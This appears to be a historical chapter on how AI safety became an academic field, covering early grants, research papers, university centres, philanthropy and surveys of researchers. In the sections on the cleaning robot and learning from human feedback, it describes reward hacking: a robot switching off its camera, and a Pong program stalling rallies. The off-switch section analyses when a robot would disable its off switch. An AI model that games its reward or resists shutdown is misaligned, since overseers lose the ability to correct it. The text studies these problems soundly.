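The clearest examples of grant winners who stayed in AI safety are among the younger ones. Owain Evans of Oxford had proposed to infer people's preferences even when they procrastinate or act on impulse, since existing algorithms assumed that everyone plans perfectly. By January 2017, the Future of Humanity Institute reported, he was presenting a published paper on learning from "ignorant and inconsistent agents". He has remained in the field. Paul Christiano, a Berkeley doctoral student who received $50,000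 to study how a machine could act as its human overseer would have wished, later helped develop learning from human feedback at OpenAI. Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford doctoral student who received $88,050 for a summer school, later became a professor at Berkeley, where he works on AI safety.

Among the senior grant winners, Russell made the largest commitment, founding a research centre at Berkeley in 2016. Bostrom's institute grew for some years, but Oxford closed it in 2024.

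## University centres and publishable research problems, 2016 to 2019

The first grants paid professors to work on AI safety, but doctoral students also needed thesis problems that were small enough to finish, with methods that reviewers recognised and results that other people could check. Between 2016 and 2019 a handful of papers supplied such problems, and new university centres hired people to work on them. The researchers who wrote these papers mostly left out human extinction, which made the work easier to publish but makes it hard to tell how much of the original worry their colleagues had accepted.

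### Five problems for a cleaning robot

The most influential list of problems was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), by six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Two of them, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had won grants in FLI's first round, and a third, Dario Amodei, had helped Open Philanthropy review the applications. The six researchers wrote about accidents, meaning cases in which a designer had one task in mind and the system did something harmful and unexpected. They sorted accidents by where the design had gone wrong and illustrated each kind with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

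Two of the five problems arise because the designer gave the robot the wrong objective. The robot may knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room (a "negative side effect"). The robot may also earn its reward without doing the job ("reward hacking"). If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can switch off its camera. In the third problem, "scalable oversight", the designer can recognise the right behaviour, but checking it often is impractical. For example, the robot should throw away a sweet wrapper and keep a stray phone, but it can't ask the office staff about every object. The last two problems concern learning. A robot that experiments with mopping techniques should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket ("safe exploration"). Habits it learned in an office may also be dangerous on a factory floor ("distributional shift").

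Little of this was new. In 1994, Weld and Etzioni had described a construction robot that left a steamroller on the highway. But Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments for each problem and described the problems in terms of current machine learning. For side effects, they considered penalizing a robot according to how far the environment was from its starting state. A robot with that penalty would also try to stop everyone else from changing anything. The designer could instead compare the present state with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing can cause harm if, for example, the robot is holding a heavy box.

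"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considers penalising "empowerment", a measure of how precisely an agent's actions can control its surroundings. This fails too. A button that cuts the power to a million homes gives an agent only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not press it. An agent penalised for empowerment might also smash a vase now to remove the option of smashing it later. Ideas like these, which partly work and have known faults, are more useful to a student than a finished theory because they leave problems to solve.

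The framing suited reviewers because they could judge whether, for example, a robot broke fewer vases without taking a position on superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues cited Bostrom's scenarios but wrote that invoking them could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They chose problems "ready for experimentation today", and two of these, exploration and distributional shift, already had a sizeable literature. Readers who feared superintelligence also had a reason to be interested, since Amodei and colleagues expected the same problems to matter more as AI became more capable.

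*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits the list with turning philosophers' concerns into a technical agenda. The credit is fair for side effects and reward hacking, but machine-learning researchers were already studying the other kinds of accident on the list for their own reasons.

A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of the problems into test environments built on small grids of squares. Two standard learning algorithms became quite good at earning the reward they could see. As the researchers expected, they failed the tests in which that reward left out something the designers wanted, because neither algorithm had a way to handle the omission. Machine-learning researchers are used to treating a test that existing methods fail as a problem to work on.

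*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the problems on the list with real cases and finds aspects of those cases that the framework does not adequately address. The framework sorts accidents by the faulty step in the technical design, so it has no obvious place for, for example, an accident that happens because a hospital bought an unsuitable system and ignored complaints about it.

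### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Russell's group at Berkeley took a more mathematical approach, building on his proposal that machines should learn people's objectives through inverse reinforcement learning. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) found a flaw in the standard method, which assumes that the person being watched acts as efficiently as she would alone. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee would instead slow down, explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is.

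"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016) defined the value alignment problem as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on the state of the world, both players' actions and a parameter θ, which represents what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The rules do not require the human to teach or the robot to learn, but both often earn more reward if they do.

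"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose that θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that began by treating every value of θ as equally likely then concludes that θ is above 0.5, with an average of 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she had made one of each, she would have lost 0.04 on her own turn, but the robot would have inferred that she values the two about equally and made 50 of each, worth 50. An expert demonstration is therefore not always the best way to teach a robot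 what a person values.

Games between players with different information are usually extremely hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this one is easier because θ is the only information the players don't share. The game reduces to a decision problem for a single agent, and the robot can play optimally by tracking only the current state and its beliefs about θ. The reduced problem may still be very hard. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a way to solve larger cases, including one set in a kitchen, where the person sometimes waits because reaching for an ingredient would probably mislead the robot about the recipe. The researchers admitted that they were "still far from addressing value alignment" in the real world.

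### The off-switch game

The same four researchers then examined Omohundro's claim that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to keep people from switching it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is considering an action but is unsure what the action is worth to the human. The robot can act at once and bypass her, switch itself off (worth 0), or defer by announcing the action and waiting while she decides whether to press the switch.

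Suppose a robot believes an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, which is worse than the 0 it gets by switching itself off. If it defers to a human who knows the true value, she will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the robot does best to leave its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this in general for a human who always chooses correctly. Deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, because the human's decision works like free information, which cannot make a sensible decision-maker worse off.

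If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whatever is at stake, deferring in the same example is worth 6 − 14e. It remains the best option until she is wrong about 43% of the time. Above that rate, the robot switches itself off. A more confident robot stops deferring at a lower error rate, and it acts instead of switching off.

| Robot's belief about the action | Human's error rate | Act at once | Switch off | Defer |
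|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 (60%) or −20 (40%) | 0% | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| +10 (60%) or −20 (40%) | 10% | −2 | 0 | 4.6 |
| +10 (60%) or −20 (40%) | 50% | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| +10 (95%) or −20 (5%) | 0% | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 |
| +10 (95%) or −20 (5%) | 20% | 8.5 | 0 | 7.4 |
| +10 for certain | 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| +10 for certain | 10% | 10 | 0 | 9 |

A robot that is certain of an action's value gains nothing by deferring to a human, even one who never makes mistakes. If the human might make a mistake, the robot has a reason to disable its off switch. This is true even if the robot's certainty is unjustified. A robot that is sure of a false objective will treat the human's attempt to stop it as an error.

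Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a slightly different model of error, in which people make more mistakes when less is at stake, but found the same trade-off. They did not think a machine should always defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. Designers also cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea of what people want is useless. The model assumes that the robot can learn about the objective only from the human's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn about the objective that way, and then decide for itself.

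Admirers sometimes left out these conditions. Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a recommendation to donors, says that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning provably leads to machines that are "necessarily deferential to humans". The off-switch game is a counterexample unless one adds assumptions about the human's judgement and the robot's uncertainty.

The off-switch game was simple enough that other researchers could work on it without sharing Russell's view of the future. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recast it in a standard form from game theory, in which "Nature" first picks the value of the robot's action at random. Critics could change one of the game's assumptions and calculate the result, whereas Omohundro's listeners had argued about whether economics describes intelligence.

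### Learning from human preferences

Neither Berkeley model explained how people could convey a complicated preference to a deep-learning system. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues did this by asking people to compare video clips. Five of the six researchers listed OpenAI or DeepMind as their affiliation. Christiano and colleagues noted that their method could count as a special case of the Berkeley game, one in which the human can only state preferences.

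The system has one neural network that chooses actions and another that predicts how much reward to give each moment. A person watches two clips of the first network's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. Training adjusts the second network to match these choices. If it gives the clips total rewards of R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the person will prefer the first is e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂). This is 50% when the totals are equal and about 88% when the first is higher by 2. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the first network to maximise the predicted reward. The researchers used several reward predictors and asked people mainly about the pairs of clips on which the predictors disagreed most.

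After 700 comparisons per task, the system performed nearly as well on eight simulated robotics tasks as one trained on the true reward. The researchers also tested it on the seven Atari games from DeepMind's 2013 paper, using 5,500 comparisons per game, with more mixed results. In the driving game Enduro, training on human feedback worked better than training a comparable algorithm on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. In Q\*bert, the system never got past the first level, perhaps because the short clips were confusing.

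People judged less than 1% of what the system did. A typical answer took three to five seconds, and a whole task took between half an hour and five hours of human time. For an Atari game, the researchers estimated about $36 of labour at the US minimum wage and $25 of computing, amounts a university laboratory could afford.

The best-known result was a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour, without anyone having to write a formula for a backflip. The researchers made those comparisons themselves, so the result is not evidence that untrained people could teach such a behaviour. The main tests, however, relied mostly on contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm.

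In one case of reward hacking, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to very long rallies. This happened when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, so people had to keep giving feedback as the program's behaviour changed. The method also depended on people being able to judge what they saw, which was already difficult with two-second clips of Q\*bert. It therefore greatly reduced the human effort that oversight required but did not solve the harder part of scalable oversight. The method later became a standard part of training chatbots.

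### New centres at Cambridge, Berkeley and Stanford

In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, gave Cambridge £10 million over ten years for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. FLI's grants ran for three years at most. The philosopher Huw Price led the centre with Zoubin Ghahramani, a professor of machine learning, and Bostrom, Shanahan and Russell led branches at Oxford, Imperial College and Berkeley. Its remit extended beyond catastrophic risks and included autonomous weapons. In *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) expected about ten postdoctoral jobs and thought that ten years of funding would help make lasting careers in the subject possible for talented people.

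Russell's own centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), followed in August 2016 with a grant of $5,555,550 over five years from Open Philanthropy. The grant was not far short of FLI's entire first round. Russell already had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from the US military's research agency DARPA and $1.5 million from Leverhulme, but he had plans for most of it and would not have announced a centre without much more funding. He thought the centre could spend up to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year.

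Open Philanthropy said it made the grant because it expected a centre to make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps make a career of it, and to let those already in the field spend more time on it. It also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would establish the subject as part of machine learning. It had studied how philanthropists built other fields, and believed that new academic centres were a very common part of the successful cases.

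The other professors involved gave the plan credibility. Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan joined from computer science, and Tom Griffiths joined from psychology. Abbeel and Dragan had written the two Berkeley papers with Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Joseph Halpern of Cornell and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja of Michigan were established AI researchers. So was Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the sceptical 2009 panel.

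Open Philanthropy also forecast a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would consider the centre's reputation reasonably good. Those are modest odds for a grant of this size. The funder's own advisers would judge the reputation, so the test was partly internal.

CHAI grew. A few years after its founding, its leaders counted nine faculty investigators and about 25 doctoral students in a message that Founders Pledge reproduces. Founders Pledge also reports that 85 people attended the centre's third annual workshop in May 2019. In 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with a grant of $11,955,246 over five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*.

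Stanford's centre had different origins. An early leaflet from the Stanford Center for AI Safety lists four professors, among them Clark Barrett and David Dill, who specialised in proving that hardware and software meet their specifications, and Mykel Kochenderfer of the aeronautics department. They wanted to help society adopt AI systems by establishing confidence in them. This aim was closer to aircraft certification than to Bostrom's work, and such a centre could have existed without any debate about superintelligence. Much of what universities called AI safety in these years was similar.

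### Workshops, principles and fellowships

Researchers could present AI safety work at existing conferences. MIRI's paper on corrigibility appeared at a workshop of AAAI's 2015 conference, and that December the main machine-learning conference, now called NeurIPS, hosted a high-level symposium on the future of AI. By 2021, according to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021), safety workshops and panels were regularly held at NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI, though the field had no independent conference. NeurIPS also accepted several of the Berkeley group's papers for its main programme, including one on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. These papers are better evidence of wider acceptance than workshops, whose organisers often already care about the subject.

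In January 2017 FLI held a second large conference at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met eight years earlier. Participants agreed on 23 principles for AI, each supported by at least 90% of them. Several were more explicit than the 2015 letter, including one that called for planning against catastrophic or existential risks and another that called for strict controls on systems that improve themselves. Thousands of people later signed the principles, which were not binding and gave doctoral students far less to work on than the cleaning robot example in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

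Doctoral students could also get funding directly. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* announced about $1.245 million over five years for seven students, chosen from more than 180 applicants. Its *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* reported about $2.325 million for eight students, chosen from more than 175 applicants. In 2020, more than 380 people applied for ten places.

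Of the first seven fellows, Aditi Raghunathan at Stanford worked on machine learning that remains provably reliable when someone tries to fool it, Felix Berkenkamp in Zurich on robots that learn without breaking safety limits, and Ruth Fong at Oxford on what happens inside neural networks. The other four studied subjects such as language, statistical inference and poker. Open Philanthropy gave the fellows a "broad mandate" to decide which research was most valuable, but it had selected them partly for their interest in AI's long-term effects. The number of applicants shows that students were willing to profess that interest in return for several years of funding, but not how many of them had it.

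### Philanthropy and one intellectual community

By 2019 Open Philanthropy had helped fund FLI's grants, CHAI and the fellowships. Founders Pledge, which recommended CHAI to other donors, relied on Open Philanthropy's research and had received grants from it. So few funders can shape a field by choosing whose work continues, even without telling anyone what to conclude. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a scholarly chapter, finds that donors in this area focused unusually heavily on technical questions rather than social ones. It also notes that funders get little useful feedback on their strategy if the harms they fear have not happened yet.

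The fullest version of this criticism comes from Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton. In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, published in 2024, they argue that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. The groups shared an interest in existential risk, in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and in longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority. Ahmed's team examined web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions, and concluded that these activities reinforced one another. A student might join a reading group on *Superintelligence*, get career advice from the same community, take a job at an AI company and read safety research on the community's forums.

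Ahmed spoke more bluntly in an interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, saying that the subject would not have "catapulted into public attention" without hundreds of millions of dollars from philanthropies, and that people built quickly on forum posts that nobody had peer-reviewed. She also said that her team began looking for people in the field through the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism, so the search probably led them to effective altruists. The team started work in 2022, so its study is only indirect evidence about the years before 2020, when the field was smaller and FTX's fund did not exist.

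*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) gives a different picture. It reviews mainly peer-reviewed research and finds a wide range of practical work on present systems, such as making them resist deliberate attacks. Much of this work extends older engineering concerns about safety. But a review of peer-reviewed papers will miss most of what happens on forums, and a study of forums will miss most verification engineers. Both descriptions can be accurate because they cover different people who use the same name for their work. Stanford's founders fit this paper's description, CHAI's main funder fits the earlier one, and CHAI partly fits both.

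Open Philanthropy could defend its role by pointing out that hardly anyone else was offering money. In 2016 it knew of no other funder that would consider giving CHAI a substantial amount soon. Russell had applied to the National Science Foundation (NSF) for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but competition was strong and the answer was months away. There was some public money, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged NSF support for the off-switch paper alongside support from Open Philanthropy and FLI. Still, without philanthropy CHAI would probably have started later or been much smaller.

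*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) accepts the criticism that a close community that relies on trust and reputation risks becoming a monoculture, and proposes rules under which researchers would publish their materials and let outsiders check their claims. The Berkeley papers and the preference experiments already met much of that standard, since anyone could check the proofs or repeat the training. Outsiders could less easily check the judgement that these problems deserved funding over others in AI.

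### How far mainstream researchers joined

A few senior academics, including Selman and the other professors at CHAI, publicly supported AI safety and supervised or advised people who worked on it. But Open Philanthropy, which had good reason to look for others, knew of no other mainstream academic of Russell's seniority who was as focused on the risks of advanced AI. Most of his colleagues at the centre had large research programmes on other subjects.

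A wider group accepted the technical problems without the reasons that had led Russell or Christiano to them. The clearest sign came four years after *Concrete Problems*, when *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) began by observing that no technical research agenda known to its writers explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. The omission may have been tactful, since many people in the field talked readily about extinction in private or on forums. Even so, a reviewer could approve papers on side effects for years without having to say whether he found the larger danger plausible.

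Outside this group, the usual attitude was closer to suspicion. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compares the reaction to the suspicion people feel towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Both were speaking years later. Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy, which has since been renamed, but the article is unflattering to the field that Open Philanthropy funded. Their recollections fit Ahmed's remark that academic computer scientists took part in AI safety but that it was "not mainstream".

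## Objections from AI researchers and what surveys of them found

Most academics who dismissed AI safety never wrote down their reasons. A few well-known AI researchers did, mostly between 2014 and 2019. They argued that human-level AI was too far off to study, that intelligent machines would not want power, that the people raising the alarm did not understand the technology, or that the subject drew attention from harms AI was already causing. Most machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 considered aligning very advanced AI less valuable to work on than other problems in the field. Nearly half still wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, and by 2022 more than two thirds did.

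### The distance to human-level AI

Andrew Ng said in 2015 that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Nobody has set foot on Mars, so nobody could say what the problem would look like there or test a solution. This argument is better than saying there is plenty of time, because it could hold even if human-level AI arrived fairly soon. An engineer in 1800 who wanted to make air travel safe could have done very little. Some early safety research supports Ng. Weld and Etzioni's 1994 method, for example, was for planning programs, which work quite differently from the neural networks that later took over the field.

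Russell answered in *Human Compatible* that a closer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they arrived. AI companies were already spending heavily on developing human-level AI. Nobody knew how long it would take to solve the control problem, so a long wait for human-level AI was not a good reason to put off the work. Researchers could also study some problems, such as reward hacking, in existing programs.

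Much of the early argument was about how soon advanced AI might arrive. In *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks*, Muehlhauser (2015) listed nine of his own replies to critics, six of which dealt with this question. Luke Muehlhauser had just left his post as director of MIRI and chose which critics to answer, so the list may not be representative, but the six included replies to Ng, LeCun and Etzioni.

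Recent progress has undermined the claim that the technology is too distant to study. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecasts gave an even chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. The researchers also expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but it did so within three. In a separate survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one recent batch soon after the survey closed.

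### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked the Fellows of AAAI, mostly senior researchers whom the society has honoured, when they thought superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 responses, a response rate of 41%. Nobody chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He published the results in MIT Technology Review under a headline saying that the experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity.

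That autumn the same magazine printed *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply by Russell and Allan Dafoe, a Yale political scientist and research associate of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked experts only when they expected superintelligence, not whether they thought it dangerous. Russell had taken part in the poll and answered "more than 25 years". Etzioni had therefore counted Russell's answer as evidence that experts were not worried, although he was one of the best known of those who were. Dafoe and Russell wrote that the same figures could have supported a headline saying that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. They also asked whether people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change if most of the damage was more than 25 years away.

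Etzioni had also complained that Bostrom's book relied on surveys of researchers for its predicted dates. Dafoe and Russell defended those surveys, but their summary made the evidence sound stronger than it was. They wrote that Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Only 29 of the 100 had replied, so that majority could have been as few as 15 people.

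Dafoe and Russell were right on the main point, that a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive does not show whether the forecaster thinks it will be safe. Etzioni's poll is still useful evidence on the narrower question of urgency, since hardly any of these senior researchers expected superintelligence within 25 years, and the quarter who answered "never" had no reason to fear it. On 2 November Etzioni replied that he, Dafoe and Russell agreed on several points, including that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but did not withdraw his reading of the poll.

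Etzioni was also on the panel that wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, published in September 2016. It was the first report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which Horvitz had started after the 2009 AAAI panel. The 2016 panel, chaired by Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin, found no cause for concern that AI was an "imminent threat to humankind". Russell and Bostrom had never said that the threat was imminent, so this finding did not contradict Russell's argument, though newspaper readers could easily have thought it did. The panel looked only as far as 2030 and wrote mainly about the effects of AI on life in a typical North American city, such as changes in transport, healthcare and policing.

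Four years later Etzioni made his position easier to test by naming some warning signs. *new article from oren etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists them, including fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, programs that formulate their own learning problems, and success on short language puzzles that require common sense, like his sentence about the Styrofoam table. Language models now solve such puzzles easily, and driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities. By Etzioni's test, there is more reason to worry now than in 2016.

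### The wish for power

Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, argued that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate, an objection that applies regardless of when advanced AI arrives. Humans compete for rank because they descend from social animals in which rank helped with survival and reproduction. Orangutans are clever too, but they live mostly alone and show little interest in dominating one another. Machines have no such ancestry, so LeCun concluded that they would seek power only if somebody built them to. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this argument to a wide audience in 2019.

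Russell replied in a public Facebook discussion that autumn that a robot told only to fetch coffee doesn't need a survival instinct to resist being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. Omohundro had made this argument in 2008, and it doesn't depend on the machine having evolved. LeCun accepted that a badly chosen objective could have this effect, but he thought engineers would have to be remarkably foolish to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards. If the machine did misbehave, he said, they could add terms to its objective. Russell doubted that they could count on this, because a machine pursuing its current objective has a reason to prevent anyone from changing that objective.

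LeCun and Russell disagreed less than their tone suggested, since both thought the outcome would depend on how people designed the machine. LeCun expected engineers to work out the safeguards while building it, as they had with aircraft engines, while Russell thought the safeguards were an unsolved research problem. The off-switch game gives some support to each view. In that model, a robot does not disable its off switch when it is unsure what people want, but it may do so when it is sure.

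Many researchers have had doubts similar to LeCun's. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043. The median answer was below an even chance for only one trait, "Take actions to attain power". But 82% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, which is the first step in Russell's argument. LeCun's objection still has serious defenders, and the long record of software accidents does not settle it, because most accidents involve no resistance to human control.

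### Experts and outsiders

In 2015 several journalists contrasted the warnings of Hawking, Musk and Gates with the calm of Ng and LeCun. The contrast was partly reasonable, because people who build AI systems see how often those systems fail and how narrow their abilities are, while a physicist or a businessman may judge them by a few impressive demonstrations. But Wiener, Good and Russell, who all knew computing well, had made the same argument before Hawking, Musk and Gates did.

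Scott Alexander's 2015 list on Slate Star Codex names ten living researchers, along with Good and Alan Turing, who had written that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. The list can't show how common such views were, because Alexander chose the names for their views. Not all ten were strictly worried, as the roboticist Hans Moravec looked forward to machines surpassing humans. Grace (2017) observed in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* that a good collection of quotations shows that worry is no longer a fringe view, but that readers also need to know the total number of researchers.

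A reader raised the subtler problem that people who believe in superintelligence may be more inclined to go into AI, just as astrophysicists may be unusually hopeful about life on Mars because hopeful people choose that career. Alexander replied that critics could not call the experts biased and everybody else ignorant, because that would leave nobody to trust. Another reader answered that both might be true. That is possible, but a critic who believes this has to address the arguments themselves, since no expert's testimony could change his mind.

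Journalists also chose which researchers to present as sceptics. Slate Star Codex quotes LeCun as calling the singularity "so far out that we can write science fiction about it". When someone asked him to clarify, he said that even a very unlikely and distant risk needed thought, precautions and guidelines. Headlines also presented Horvitz as a sceptic, though he too wanted research on small risks.

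The simple version of this objection, that only people who misunderstand AI worry about its risks, became untenable in 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, publicly changed their views. A milder version, that misunderstanding explains much of the concern, remains popular. Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers that autumn, and 55% of the researchers asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research.

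### The dispute with AI ethics researchers

Researchers in AI ethics study harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. In 2016 one of them, Kate Crawford, wrote in The New York Times that the wealthy white men who talked most about superintelligence might see it as the biggest threat, but that people who already faced discrimination had more pressing problems with AI. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru documented one such problem by testing three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The error rate was as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women, and never above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

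The ethics researchers had several reasons for objecting to the attention that existential risk received. Legislators and newspapers have limited time, and discussing superintelligence leaves less of it for problems such as faulty facial-recognition systems. Talk of godlike machines can also serve as advertising for the companies that sell AI, and it lets them discuss a future danger instead of their present conduct. Because the money for long-term safety came from a few rich donors, a small and rather uniform group had a large say in which harms were taken seriously.

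Safety researchers usually replied that the two kinds of work overlap. When a hiring program learns to reject women, its designers have specified its objective badly, as with the cleaning robot that breaks a vase. They added that a donor who cares about human extinction would probably not have funded research on bias instead. The reply is fair about methods and probably about money. It is weaker on public attention, which both sides compete for, and does not address the complaint about who sets the priorities.

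Safety and ethics researchers mostly work apart. *Mind the Gap!* examined co-authorship at major machine-learning and language conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within one field or the other. AI researchers in general seem less divided. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues gave some respondents a definition of AI safety research that included work on bias among its examples, and gave others the older definition without it. Including bias made no significant difference to how many wanted the research prioritized more. On another question, 86% thought the spread of false information by AI deserved substantial or extreme concern.

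The objection still has serious defenders. In March 2026, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues argued in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that the field of AI safety had put speculative, long-term risks ahead of more immediate and unequally distributed ones. They based this partly on their own large survey, which used a very different question from earlier surveys.

### Surveys of researchers, 2012 to 2024

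*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists from the early 1970s, before the modern debate about AI risk. About half of those who answered a question on the risk of an eventual machine "takeover" of human affairs called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to 549 people in four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited AI researchers. They received 170 responses, a rate of 31%. Assuming that human-level AI would exist at some point, participants in the general-intelligence conferences put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 24% on average, while the most-cited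 researchers put it at 8%. The published average of 18% reflects who answered as much as it reflects expert opinion, because 72 of the 170 responses came from the general-intelligence conferences and only 29 from the most-cited group.

Müller and Bostrom worried that people who found the idea absurd would not reply to their questionnaire. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus told them that it was biased and "a waste of time". They pressed 28 non-respondents to answer and got three more replies, too few to show whether their worry was justified. They did not ask whether safety research should have a higher priority, though they concluded from their results that somebody ought to do such research.

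Grace, Salvatier and colleagues ran the first survey to ask that question, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In 2016 they contacted all 1,634 authors they could reach from the 2015 NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, the two leading machine-learning conferences. They defined AI safety research as research aimed mainly at minimising the potential risks of AI systems rather than making them more capable, and gave four examples: making algorithms easier for people to interpret, long-term existential risks, formal verification, and policy research on maximising AI's public benefits. They then asked, "How much should society prioritize AI safety research", compared with its current priority, with five possible answers from "much less" to "much more".

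Katja Grace and others repeated the question with the same examples in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and again in 2023. A separate team surveyed a similar population in 2019, and *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68% of respondents wanted AI safety, "broadly defined", to have a higher priority. That team reworded many questions, so its figure is not strictly comparable with the others.

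| Year | Population | Responses | Response rate | Want safety research prioritised more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | Four groups, from philosophers to the most-cited AI researchers | 170 | 31% | Not asked |
| 2016 | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 352 | 21% | 48% |
| 2019 | Authors at the same two conferences, plus some 2016 respondents | 524 | 17% | 68% |
| 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | 738 | 17% | 69% |
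| 2023 | Authors at five conferences and one journal | 2,778 | 15% | 70% |

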